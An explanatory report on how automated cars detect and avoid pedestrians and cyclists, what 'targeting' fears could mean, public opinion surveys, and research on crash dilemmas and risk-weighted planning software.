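# Automated cars, pedestrians and cyclists: documented failures, testing, and the fear of being targeted

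## How automated cars deal with people on the road, and what "targeting" could mean

An automated car is a road vehicle in which software does part or all of the driving. It uses cameras and other sensors to detect the people and objects around it, and it steers and brakes in response. Pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists are the most exposed to its mistakes because they have no vehicle body around them. Researchers call them vulnerable road users. Automated cars have hit some of them, and in 2018 a test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Beyond malfunctions, some people fear that the cars choose whom to hit, or that they endanger some groups more than others. Each fear has to be judged on different evidence, and understanding that evidence requires some knowledge of how the cars work.

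### Levels, fleets and limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) still counts the human as the driver, even with both feet off the pedals, and requires constant supervision. At Level 3 the car drives, but a human must take the wheel on request. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits and, by SAE's definition (2022), never requires a human to take over. From Level 3 upwards, engineers call the hardware and software an automated driving system, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes crash avoidance in that system's functions.

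When a Level 2 car hits someone, a human should have been watching and braking, so the failure is at least partly human. A Level 4 robotaxi in driverless operation (Waymo's term is "rider-only") has no human driver to share the blame. Brand names make this difference harder to see. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" package still needs constant human supervision. Tesla also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

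Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest driverless record in the United States. In October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and aimed to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, a wire story citing unnamed sources. In California it gave roughly 357,000 driverless rides a week in September. Nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, so pedestrians often meet a car with nobody in it.

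Tesla is catching up with Waymo in number of vehicles, but it has driven far fewer miles. On November 17 the Texas register listed 1,507 Teslas for driverless operation and 1,321 Waymos, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though not all registered cars are necessarily carrying riders. By early September Tesla had driven one million miles without a human monitor on board, while Waymo had driven more than 200 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). About half of Tesla's Texas fleet consists of Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. They carry the public in Austin and have since expanded to Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area Tesla still puts a safety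 monitor in the car. Amazon's Zoox, which builds its own vehicle from scratch, is much smaller. It won a federal exemption that let it charge for rides in Las Vegas, and it tests in Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

China's largest service is Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu. Baidu (2026) reported that the service covered 30 cities worldwide and had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October, but did not give a fleet size. Its rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%* in the Hong Kong newspaper am730.

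All these fleets drive only where and when their operators allow. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, which covers the streets, speeds, hours and weather for which the company designed the system. Waymo extends its domain in steps. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Sometimes a weakness in perception sets the limit. When Tesla moved its Austin closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. last autumn, its chief executive Elon Musk told people who wanted later hours that the cars still had trouble with pets in the dark, the Los Angeles Times reported. By mid-November Tesla's cars in Dallas were running around the clock. Experts also warned the newspaper that the safety figures so far come from controlled settings and mild weather. A good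 record with pedestrians on the streets and at the hours an operator chose may therefore not carry over to others.

### One pedestrian, stage by stage

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb at dusk, from behind a parked van, into the path of a robotaxi. In the classic design, a chain of separate programs processes the car's image of her, and each program can fail in its own way.

Cameras record a pedestrian's shape and colour. Waymo and Zoox cars also use lidar, which measures her distance by bouncing laser pulses off her and works in darkness as well as in daylight; Tesla doesn't use lidar. Radar, where a car has it, measures her speed towards or away from the car. A detector, usually a neural network, searches this data many times a second and draws a box around each thing it finds, with a confidence score. Engineers choose how high the score must be before the car reacts. Too high a threshold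 makes the software ignore real people, while too low a threshold makes the car brake hard for steam and shadows and risk being hit from behind. The car may fail to detect a pedestrian because a van hides her, or because her dark coat against dark tarmac keeps her score below the threshold.

A classifier then attaches a label such as pedestrian, cyclist, car or unknown object. Later programs use this label to predict movement, since a cyclist tends to keep going along the lane while a pedestrian may cross it. Someone who wheels a bicycle or rides a mobility scooter does not fit these categories well. The car can still brake for a person it has mislabeled, but it may predict their movement incorrectly.

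A single detection gives a pedestrian's position but little information about her direction, so a tracker links detections over time. It predicts where she will be a fraction of a second later, matches the nearest new detection to that point, and updates its estimate of her speed. One missed frame does little harm, but a long run of misses is harmful. If a detector missed her one time in ten and each miss were independent, ten misses in a row would occur once in ten billion tries. Long runs are more common than that because the conditions that cause one miss, such as a particular coat in shadow, often persist into the next frames. The tracker can also lose her history, for instance when the system reclassifies her, and treat her as a new object with no past positions or speed.

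A predictor uses the track, the label and the road layout to work out several possible paths and give each a probability. For a pedestrian, it might give a 70% chance that she keeps walking, 20% that she stops and 10% that she turns back. If she breaks into a run and the predictor gave that almost no weight, the car will have prepared for the wrong path even though it detected her and labelled her correctly.

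The planner is the last step in a repeating cycle. It generates many combinations of speed and steering, scores each with a cost function (a formula that penalises collisions, harsh braking, leaving the lane and so on), and sends the one with the lowest penalty to the brakes and wheels.

A car can hit someone even when its perception system makes no mistakes, if it is going too fast to stop in time. The distance it needs to stop is roughly *vt + v²/2a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* the deceleration. With a half-second delay and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 mph stops with almost two metres to spare if the woman appears 12 metres ahead. At 25 mph, it hits her at about 13 mph. The detector works correctly in both cases. If there was an error, it came earlier, when the planner set a speed of 25 mph for passing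 a van that could hide someone.

An automated car can also fail after the impact. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car but dangerous when a person is under the chassis, so the car has to detect whether it hit a person and where that person is now. Waymo told Senator Markey that it designed its system to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from staff. The safety of such a design depends heavily on the car identifying the type of collision correctly.

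Some newer systems replace much of this chain with one large network. The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* says Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving. The network takes in camera images and outputs driving commands. The same errors remain possible but are harder to locate, because an investigator may find no stored label or forecast to check after a crash, only a late command. If drivers in the training video gave way less often to some pedestrians than to others, the network could also learn to do the same, even if no engineer intended it. The two designs overlap, since classic systems use neural networks at most stages and developers can train an end-to-end network to output objects and forecasts along the way.

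### What remote staff can and cannot do

Driverless cars also have office staff who support them remotely, and seven companies described this work to Senator Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can offer information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also ruled out remote driving. Waymo makes one narrow exception, in which a trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast lane at 2 mph. By February, the company had never used this outside training. Tesla allows the most remote control. As a last resort, its staff may take over a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to Tesla's reply in the same set of letters.

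Remote agents would not help the woman behind the van, because only the on-board software is responsible for avoiding a collision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests from the cars instead of watching the road. A message takes about a quarter of a second to travel one way between a car and Waymo's overseas staff, and a car at 25 mph covers nearly three metres in that time.

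Remote advice can still lead a car to make a mistake. The companies all told the senator that their cars would reject unsafe suggestions, and Waymo pointed to a video in which its car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey was not persuaded and cited a federal investigation of a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff step in, so outsiders cannot judge how rare such errors are. In August 2026 the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC (2026), published guidance on training remote staff, but following it is voluntary.

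### Four things "targeting" could mean

The word covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them can be useless for another.

Targeting by design would mean that someone built or trained the software to steer harm towards particular people. Evidence could include a term in the cost function that lowers the penalty for hitting certain people, internal instructions to that effect, or a log showing that the planner took a path towards a person when a harmless one was available. An end-to-end network may have no such cost term to read, so the better test is to replay the same scene many times, changing only the person in it, and see whether the car turns towards some people and away from others. If the path stays the same whoever is there, that counts against design, as does a crash log that shows the car braking, however late. A gap in injury rates would not be enough to show design,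 since unintended effects of training or differences in exposure can also produce one.

In targeting by takeover, an outsider uses or manipulates a car in order to hurt someone. Signs of this include commands from an unauthorised account, tampered software, forged sensor signals, and a remote session open at the moment of impact. Intact logs with no outside input are evidence against it. Limits on what remote staff can do are also evidence against it, up to a point. Interiano argued that outsiders cannot drive Aurora's trucks remotely because the trucks accept no remote steering or braking. That follows for someone who steals an agent's login, but the argument is weaker for an intruder who alters the vehicle's own software, because the staff tool's limits may then no longer apply.

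A situational failure is an error that the car repeats, without intent, in a certain kind of scene, such as around a stopped school bus or on a flooded street, no matter who is present. Growth tends to expose these failures. As Waymo spread to 15 cities, its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, in the words of The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A failure is probably situational if the car makes the same mistake with different people in the same setting, and the evidence is stronger if the mistake stops after a software change aimed at that setting. If the car makes the mistake with some people but not others in the same setting, this explanation fails.

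That leaves unequal risk, a higher chance for some groups of being missed or struck although nobody intends it. It is the hardest of the four to test, because the risk to a group depends on two things at once. For group *g*, adding up over all kinds of scene *s*:

risk(*g*) = Σ P(*s* | *g*) × P(struck | *s*, *g*)

A group's risk of being hit by an automated car depends on two factors: how often its members are near one in a given situation, and how likely the car is to hit them there. A detector that misses dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, at the same distance and in the same light, would raise the second factor for dark-skinned pedestrians. Equal detection rates under matched conditions would be evidence against that kind of bias, but the groups' total risk could still differ. Children are around school buses far more often than adults, so a failure specific to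 school buses mostly endangers children even if the software treats everyone the same. Similarly, adjusting for street lighting helps researchers assess the detector, but it may hide a real difference in danger if one group more often has to walk along unlit roads. Detection audits measure part of the second factor. Crash counts reflect both factors, and few include enough detail about the victims to separate them.

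## Surveys of what the public fears

Pollsters usually ask people whether they would ride in an automated car. They ask less often how people would feel walking or cycling near one, although pedestrians have no say in whether the cars use the street. Most people answer both questions negatively, and Americans' answers about walking near the cars have barely changed since 2019.

### Riding, walking and cycling

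In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 7% would be extremely or very comfortable, while 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable. The motoring organisation AAA uses stronger wording, and in its 2025 survey six in ten Americans said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Kelley Blue Book reported that the AAA survey had 888 respondents and that 53% of drivers would not choose a robotaxi. In an eight-country YouGov comparison covered by Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, 43% of people in Singapore would be comfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 31% in the United States and 20% in Britain.

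YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) also covers people outside the car. In May 2026 the company asked 1,112 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel how safe they would feel in different roles, with and without driverless cars. The table combines the "somewhat unsafe" and "very unsafe" answers.

| Role | Unsafe with driverless cars | Unsafe with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 61% | 12% |
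| Driver | 58% | 21% |
| Pedestrian | 62% | 26% |

About as many people feel unsafe walking near driverless cars as riding in them (first column). But a quarter already feel unsafe walking near cars with human drivers, so driverless cars raise the share who feel unsafe by less for pedestrians (36 points) than for passengers (49 points). When YouGov asked which car is safer to meet at a crosswalk, 61% chose one driven by an average person and 11% chose the driverless one.

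In YouGov's *How safe or unsafe would you feel as a pedestrian* (2019), 60% said they would feel unsafe when asked almost the same pedestrian question. The figure was 64% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* in March 2025 and 66% when YouGov repeated the question that September. Gallup found a small shift against the technology on a broader question. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 36% of Americans in October 2025 thought roads would be safest with only human-operated cars, up from 29% in 2018.

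The largest recent academic survey, reported in Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, had similar results. It covered 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 25% would feel comfortable riding alone in an automated car, and 22% would feel comfortable walking or biking near one. The second question combines pedestrians with cyclists, as do most surveys that cover either.

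In *Driverless Futures?* (2022), Tennant, Stares and colleagues asked members of the US public to imagine meeting a human-driven or a self-driving vehicle in several situations, with separate questions about pedestrians and cyclists. For someone crossing a quiet suburban road on foot or in a wheelchair, 61% preferred the human driver and 32% the self-driving vehicle. For a cyclist on a narrow suburban street, the gap was smaller, at 55% to 37%. Many respondents may rarely cycle, so their answers are weak evidence of what regular cyclists think.

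### People who know the cars

People who have ridden in an automated car are much more comfortable with them. In Pew's survey, 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala found that past riders were also about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable walking or biking near one.

People who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in one, so riding may not have changed their minds. Riders also differ from other people in education. Of people with graduate degrees, 18% had ridden, compared with 3% of those with some college or an associate degree. *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that Cox Automotive, which sells services and technology to the car trade, asked riders whether their view had changed, and 83% said it had improved.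 This is better evidence that riding changes people's views, but it relies on riders remembering their earlier views and leaves out everyone who refused to ride.

Comparing cities partly avoids this problem, since residents encounter the cars whether they ride or not. Robotaxis have operated in San Francisco for years, and in a newspaper poll of 1,077 registered voters there, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing while 18% were negative, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Evidence from Phoenix gives less support to the idea that exposure makes people more favourable. Tennant and colleagues surveyed 152 people in and around the city, where companies had tested and run the cars for several years. Respondents were slightly more favourable than other Americans but slightly less so than people elsewhere in the Southwest.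 Only three had used the service, and just over half had never seen it or didn't know it existed.

### Pittsburgh before and after the Tempe death

Uber began testing automated cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, so cyclists and pedestrians there encountered them early. *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017), from the local cycling and walking group BikePGH, reports 1,119 responses, 321 of them from the group's donors. Respondents felt slightly more comfortable sharing the road with the test cars than with human drivers. The test cars carried staff who could take over. Respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the city as a whole.

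Many respondents praised the cars for keeping to the speed limit and signalling. Others described cars that passed cyclists too closely or failed to stop for people waiting at crosswalks. One cyclist reported being hit by a wing mirror, which Uber denied. The most common criticism was about how the companies answered complaints.

BikePGH repeated its survey after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018, and published the results from 795 respondents in *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019). By then 53% of respondents had cycled near an automated car, up from 35%. Respondents still felt safer around automated cars than around human drivers, by a slightly wider margin than before. About 60% said the death had not changed their opinion about sharing the road, while 37% said their opinion had worsened. In their comments, many angrily accused Uber of neglecting safety and blaming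 the victim.

Drivers across the country reacted more strongly. AAA polls reported in Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* found that the share too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after several publicised crashes, two of them fatal. A year later it was still above 70%, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). The crashes probably contributed, but AAA's polls cannot separate the effect of Herzberg's death from that of the other crashes.

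No similar rise followed a widely reported crash in January 2026, when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica. The share of Americans who told YouGov they would feel unsafe as pedestrians was 66% four months before the crash and 62% four months after. With samples of this size, a four-point difference could easily be chance. Fear could also have risen after the crash and faded by May.

### Hacking, discrimination and deliberate targeting

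The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that 68% of US drivers in 2025 were very or extremely concerned about hacking in Level 5 cars, the SAE category for cars that could drive themselves anywhere at any time. For Level 2 driver assistance, the figure was 36%. More drivers worried about malfunction than about hacking at both levels, with 81% concerned about malfunction in Level 5 cars.

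Hacking ranks much lower in *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority. In that survey, 13% picked hacking as a concern, while 48% picked the car's ability to respond to unexpected situations and 41% the danger of collisions. Much of the gap between the two surveys probably comes from their format. The American drivers rated each concern separately and could call all of them serious, whereas Londoners could choose no more than three. Neither survey specified what a hacker might do, so someone worried about hacking may have had in mind a stalled car, a stolen one or one driven into a crowd, and only the last of these would be targeting by takeover.

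In YouGov's May 2026 poll, a quarter of respondents chose "less likelihood of discrimination" as an advantage of a driverless taxi over one with a human driver. This concerns how drivers treat passengers, not whether a car detects some pedestrians less reliably than others.

None of these pollsters has published a question on whether automated cars deliberately choose people to hit. YouGov left 59 questions from its May survey unpublished, though they may concern other subjects. In 2021 Pew asked whose safety should come first in a life-or-death situation, according to its report *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* (2022). Like those in the Moral Machine, an online experiment on crash dilemmas, this question measures what people want the cars to do, which may differ from what they fear the cars already do.

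A Russian survey found something somewhat closer to a fear of machine intent. Sostav's *60% россиян боятся беспилотных такси* reports that 60% of the 1,800 people questioned by Russian Field were afraid of driverless taxis, and gives the reason as a fear that artificial intelligence could escape human control. That is a much more general fear than the fear of a taxi choosing a victim. In Britain, Opinium found that 41% would let only companies from the UK or allied countries run driverless vehicles, while 35% did not know. People could support such a restriction because they fear sabotage, or because of concerns about spying, jobs or trade.

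Nobody can therefore say how common the fear of being targeted is. The 62% figure for people who would feel unsafe as pedestrians doesn't measure this fear, because people would give the same answer whether they expected the software to fail to detect them or to target them.

In written comments from Pittsburgh, where respondents chose their own words, those who were uneasy mostly feared that the car had not noticed them. One asked how to tell whether "AI sees me", and another complained that the cars passed with no more concern than they would show for an object. When respondents wrote about hostility, they usually meant human drivers. One hoped that automated cars would improve safety by "not deliberately harassing cyclists and walkers". These are selected comments from people who chose to respond, but they suggest that respondents feared indifference more than malice.

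### Online claims about near misses

Documented claims that a driverless car aimed at someone are hard to find. The most similar claim that fact-checkers have examined came from a video posted on X in September 2025, whose caption said a Waymo had driven onto a golf course and "nearly hit several golfers". Waymo told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that a human was driving the car to prepare for an event there (Tereszcuk, 2025, *Self-Driving Waymo Car Did NOT Drive Onto A Golf Course*). That explanation relies on Waymo's word, but the near miss can be checked against the video, and The Autopian pointed out that nobody in it was close to the car.

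Another widely shared clip showed a Waymo car driving through a police stop while a man lay on the ground. Waymo told the Daily Dot that its car and other traffic had turned into an area the police had not blocked, and that the car was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds. Some viewers joked about the car offering the suspect a lift or running him over. Others asked about situational failure, specifically how the software interprets a chaotic scene.

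### Why people see intent, and when distrust is reasonable

People readily see purpose in things that move by themselves. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as living beings, often with one bullying the others. An automated car gives people more reason to see purpose than a triangle does, since it waits, edges forward and reacts to them, and there may be no driver whose face they can read. BikePGH's own report describes test cars "impatiently passing people on bikes", though a car that passes too soon may have predicted the cyclist's path badly. Neither the experiment nor the Pittsburgh comments show how often people go further and see malice in a car.

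Experiments show little sign that people are eager to blame the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described imaginary crashes in which a pedestrian died while a human and a machine shared control of the car. If only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, but if both did, they blamed the human more. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, co-author Iyad Rahwan warned that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to excuse manufacturers. These results apply to Level 2 cars and to test cars with a safety driver, as in Tempe, but not to driverless cars. Blaming a machine for an error is also different from believing that it meant harm.

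Rare crashes can also weigh heavily because people judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can recall examples. In a study published in 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans which of two causes of death was more frequent. More of them chose tornadoes than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many people. A robotaxi that injures a child makes national news, while most pedestrian deaths caused by human drivers get little coverage. One BikePGH respondent made the same point about Tempe by citing the 5,987 pedestrians who died on US roads in 2016.

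People can reasonably infer more from a robotaxi crash than from an ordinary one. Thousands of robotaxis may run the same software, so a fault in one may be present in all, whereas a drunk driver's crash reveals little about the next driver. How much the public can learn depends on what the company discloses. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, withheld from regulators the fact that its car had dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023. Published government reports on robotaxi crashes in Los Angeles leave out locations and other details, and sceptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents.

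People who know these facts have good reason to doubt a company's account of a crash, but doubt alone is not evidence that the car targeted anyone. In the survey by Tennant and colleagues, 40% agreed that they did not trust developers to make sure the vehicles are safe, while 28% disagreed, and 90% wanted investigators to receive all the data after a collision.

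## Moral dilemmas and whether driving software chooses whom to hit

The idea that an automated car must choose its victim comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot set out in 1967. In it, a runaway tram will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. In the 2010s researchers replaced the tram with a car and the driver with software. They argued that with millions of automated cars on the road, even very unlikely crashes would happen, so programmers would have to decide in advance who should die in them. The two studies that made this idea famous asked people what a car should do and did not test any cars.

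### What people want a car to do

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed 1,928 US residents in six online studies for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. In the first study, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved.

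People were much less keen to own such a car. When participants imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. They also disliked the idea of government regulation. In the last study, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the law required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else's car to minimise deaths but their own to protect them.

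The worry for pedestrians is that carmakers will give buyers what they want. The pressure to do so is probably weaker for robotaxis, whose passengers don't choose the software and can't compare operators' settings. The participants were also paid recruits from the website Mechanical Turk, who don't represent the country's population, and they were judging cars that nobody could buy yet.

The same three researchers then joined a larger team to build the Moral Machine, an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 scenes of a car about to crash, and players chose between the outcome if it stayed on course and the outcome if it swerved. The game varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social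 status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

The team measured each preference by comparing how often players spared characters with and without a trait, averaging over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young over old. Players spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They had weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The preferences for women and for executives differed a good deal between countries. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

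The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their players' answers. The Western cluster covered North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one covered Latin America, France and some places with French ties. Players in the Eastern cluster favoured the young much less than others did. Those in the Southern cluster favoured the young more, and also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people. Players from countries with weak legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally, and those from very unequal countries gave more weight to a character's status.

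A car programmed with these preferences would put an old man crossing against the lights at greater risk than a child on a crossing. But the players chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

### Objections to the dilemmas

In both studies, it was certain who would die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic, since a real car has only probabilities about who is in front of it and what will happen to them. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 that driving is continuous risk management and seldom a sudden choice between two outcomes. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* goes further and argues that the scenarios are too contrived to inform engineering or policy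 at all. A related paper, *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, proposes testing how the cars behave in everyday driving instead.

Uncertainty also changes people's answers. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants became more willing to save pedestrians as the risk to them rose. Someone who would sacrifice a passenger to prevent a certain death might not do so to prevent a 10% chance of one, so the Moral Machine's results don't show how a real car should be programmed.

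Another problem is that the choice is forced, so a player who thinks sex should be irrelevant still has to click on the man or the woman. If such players click at random, their answers cancel out, and a small average preference for women could come from a mild preference among many players or a strong one among a few. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) addresses this criticism by adding a third option to its dilemma, a rule that treats all lives equally.

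Supporters of the dilemmas, such as Awad and colleagues, reply that people need to agree beforehand on how the car should respond, however rare such a crash is. This is a reasonable defence of discussing hard cases, but it assumes that the software contains a rule for them. Usually the software uses the same calculation for an emergency as for a parked van.

### How a planner scores a path

The planner picks the path with the lowest cost. In a simple version, that cost is

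*J*(path) = Σ *pᵢ* × *Sᵢ* + *L* + *C* + *P*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the path leads to a collision with object *i*, and *Sᵢ* is the severity of that collision. The sum runs over every object near the path. *L* is a penalty for breaking traffic law, *C* for harsh movements and *P* for lost progress.

Waymo's patents are consistent with this outline. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports that a series of patents from Google and later Waymo describes multiplying the size of each risk by its probability and adding up the results, including risks to pedestrians. One of them, Teller and Lombrozo's *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (2022), covers moves a car makes to see better, such as changing lanes to look past a truck, and describes weighing the information gained against the risk. A patent shows what a company has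 thought of, but its cars may not use that method.

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a city street, with a cyclist in the next lane and a car behind it, when a pedestrian steps out in front. The figures below are invented, and severity is scored from 0 to 100.

| Path | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car behind | Law + comfort + progress | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.90 × 80 = 72 | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 | 0 | 5 + 0 + 0 | 77.6 |
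| Brake in lane | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 0 + 1 + 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Swerve | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 | 0.25 × 60 = 15 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 3 + 0.8 + 0.2 | 20.3 |

Braking wins easily. It reduces both the chance of hitting the pedestrian and the harm if the car does hit her.

If she steps out so late that braking still leaves an 80% chance of hitting her, at a severity of 35, the cost of braking rises to 30.1. With the other figures unchanged, swerving now has the lower cost, so the car moves towards the cyclist. If the engineers had set the legal penalty for leaving the lane at 15 instead of 3, swerving would have a cost of 32.3 and the car would brake.

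In that sense the software does choose between people, and a lane penalty that an engineer set without considering cyclists can determine who bears the risk. A real planner also compares far more than three paths, including braking while steering slightly, and one of the additional paths is often better for everyone.

### What aiming at someone would require

The planner in this example uses only each person's position and motion and how badly a collision would hurt them. To make the car prefer hitting one kind of person, engineers would need a classifier that estimates a trait such as age or skin colour from the sensor data. They would then have to pass its label to the planner and multiply the severity term by a weight *m* for that group, so that *p* × *S* became *m* × *p* × *S*. A weight below 1 would make harm to that group count for less.

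In the first scene, the car would not swerve even if the cyclist's weight were zero, because the penalty would still be 5.3 for swerving and only 2.9 for braking. The weight would have to fall below about −0.16. A negative weight rewards the car for hurting the cyclist, and would be hard to explain as an oversight.

Discounting harm to a cyclist can change the car's choice when two options are nearly equal. In the late scene with the higher lane penalty, if the planner counted harm to the cyclist at 80% of its normal value, the total penalty for swerving would drop from 32.3 to 29.3, just below that for braking, and the car would swerve. A small discount could therefore get someone killed without making the car seek them out.

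Developers could also include personal traits in a planner for well-meant reasons. Older people are more likely to die in a given collision, so a harm model that used age would steer cars away from them and leave younger people with more of the risk. Similarly, a model that took account of helmets would favour hitting a cyclist who wore one over a cyclist who did not.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that deliberately leaves out age and gender. It estimates harm from the speeds and masses involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle body protects the person. If someone creates the danger by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by running out in front of the car, the planner can give less weight to part of the risk to that person. The designers never let this reduction reach 100%,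 since the car would then ignore the person altogether, and they leave its size for future research. They also concede that the car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

Some people in the industry would consider going further. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, put two dilemmas to 46 experts, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing automated cars. Seventeen cited the number of lives at stake and ten cited the rules of the road. Five, however, would take account of the victims' character, and one of them asked, "How valuable are they to society?" Three insisted on protecting the car's occupants whatever the harm to others, and one of these claimed to have heard the same priority from several companies. The crashes were imaginary and the claim about companies is hearsay, so this doesn't show that anyone has written such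 a rule into a car. But outsiders can't rule it out by assuming that no engineer would want it.

### Risk that the software shifts without anyone intending it

Planning software that ignores people's personal traits still routinely distributes risk among road users. Passing a cyclist closely saves the passenger a few seconds and puts most of the added danger on the cyclist. Krügel and Uhl describe another Google patent in which a car moves away from a truck on one side to protect itself, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. The same patent also allows the car to give vulnerable road users more room. A few numbers in a cost function could produce either behaviour.

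Geisslinger and colleagues tested how much such numbers matter. Their planner combines four principles into one risk cost:

*J*(risk) = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*R*

*B* is the average risk across all road users. *E* measures how unequally the path spreads that risk, by adding up the differences in risk between every pair of people. *M* is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and *R* is the discount for people who caused the danger. The planner also sets a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and a safer path exists, the car stays behind.

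They compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk, in 2,000 simulated scenes. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, pedestrians and cyclists faced much less risk from the ethical planner than from the selfish one, while the risk to the car was similar. But in the collisions that occurred in the simulation, the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to people outside the car, though there were few collisions. The team left the responsibility discount out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

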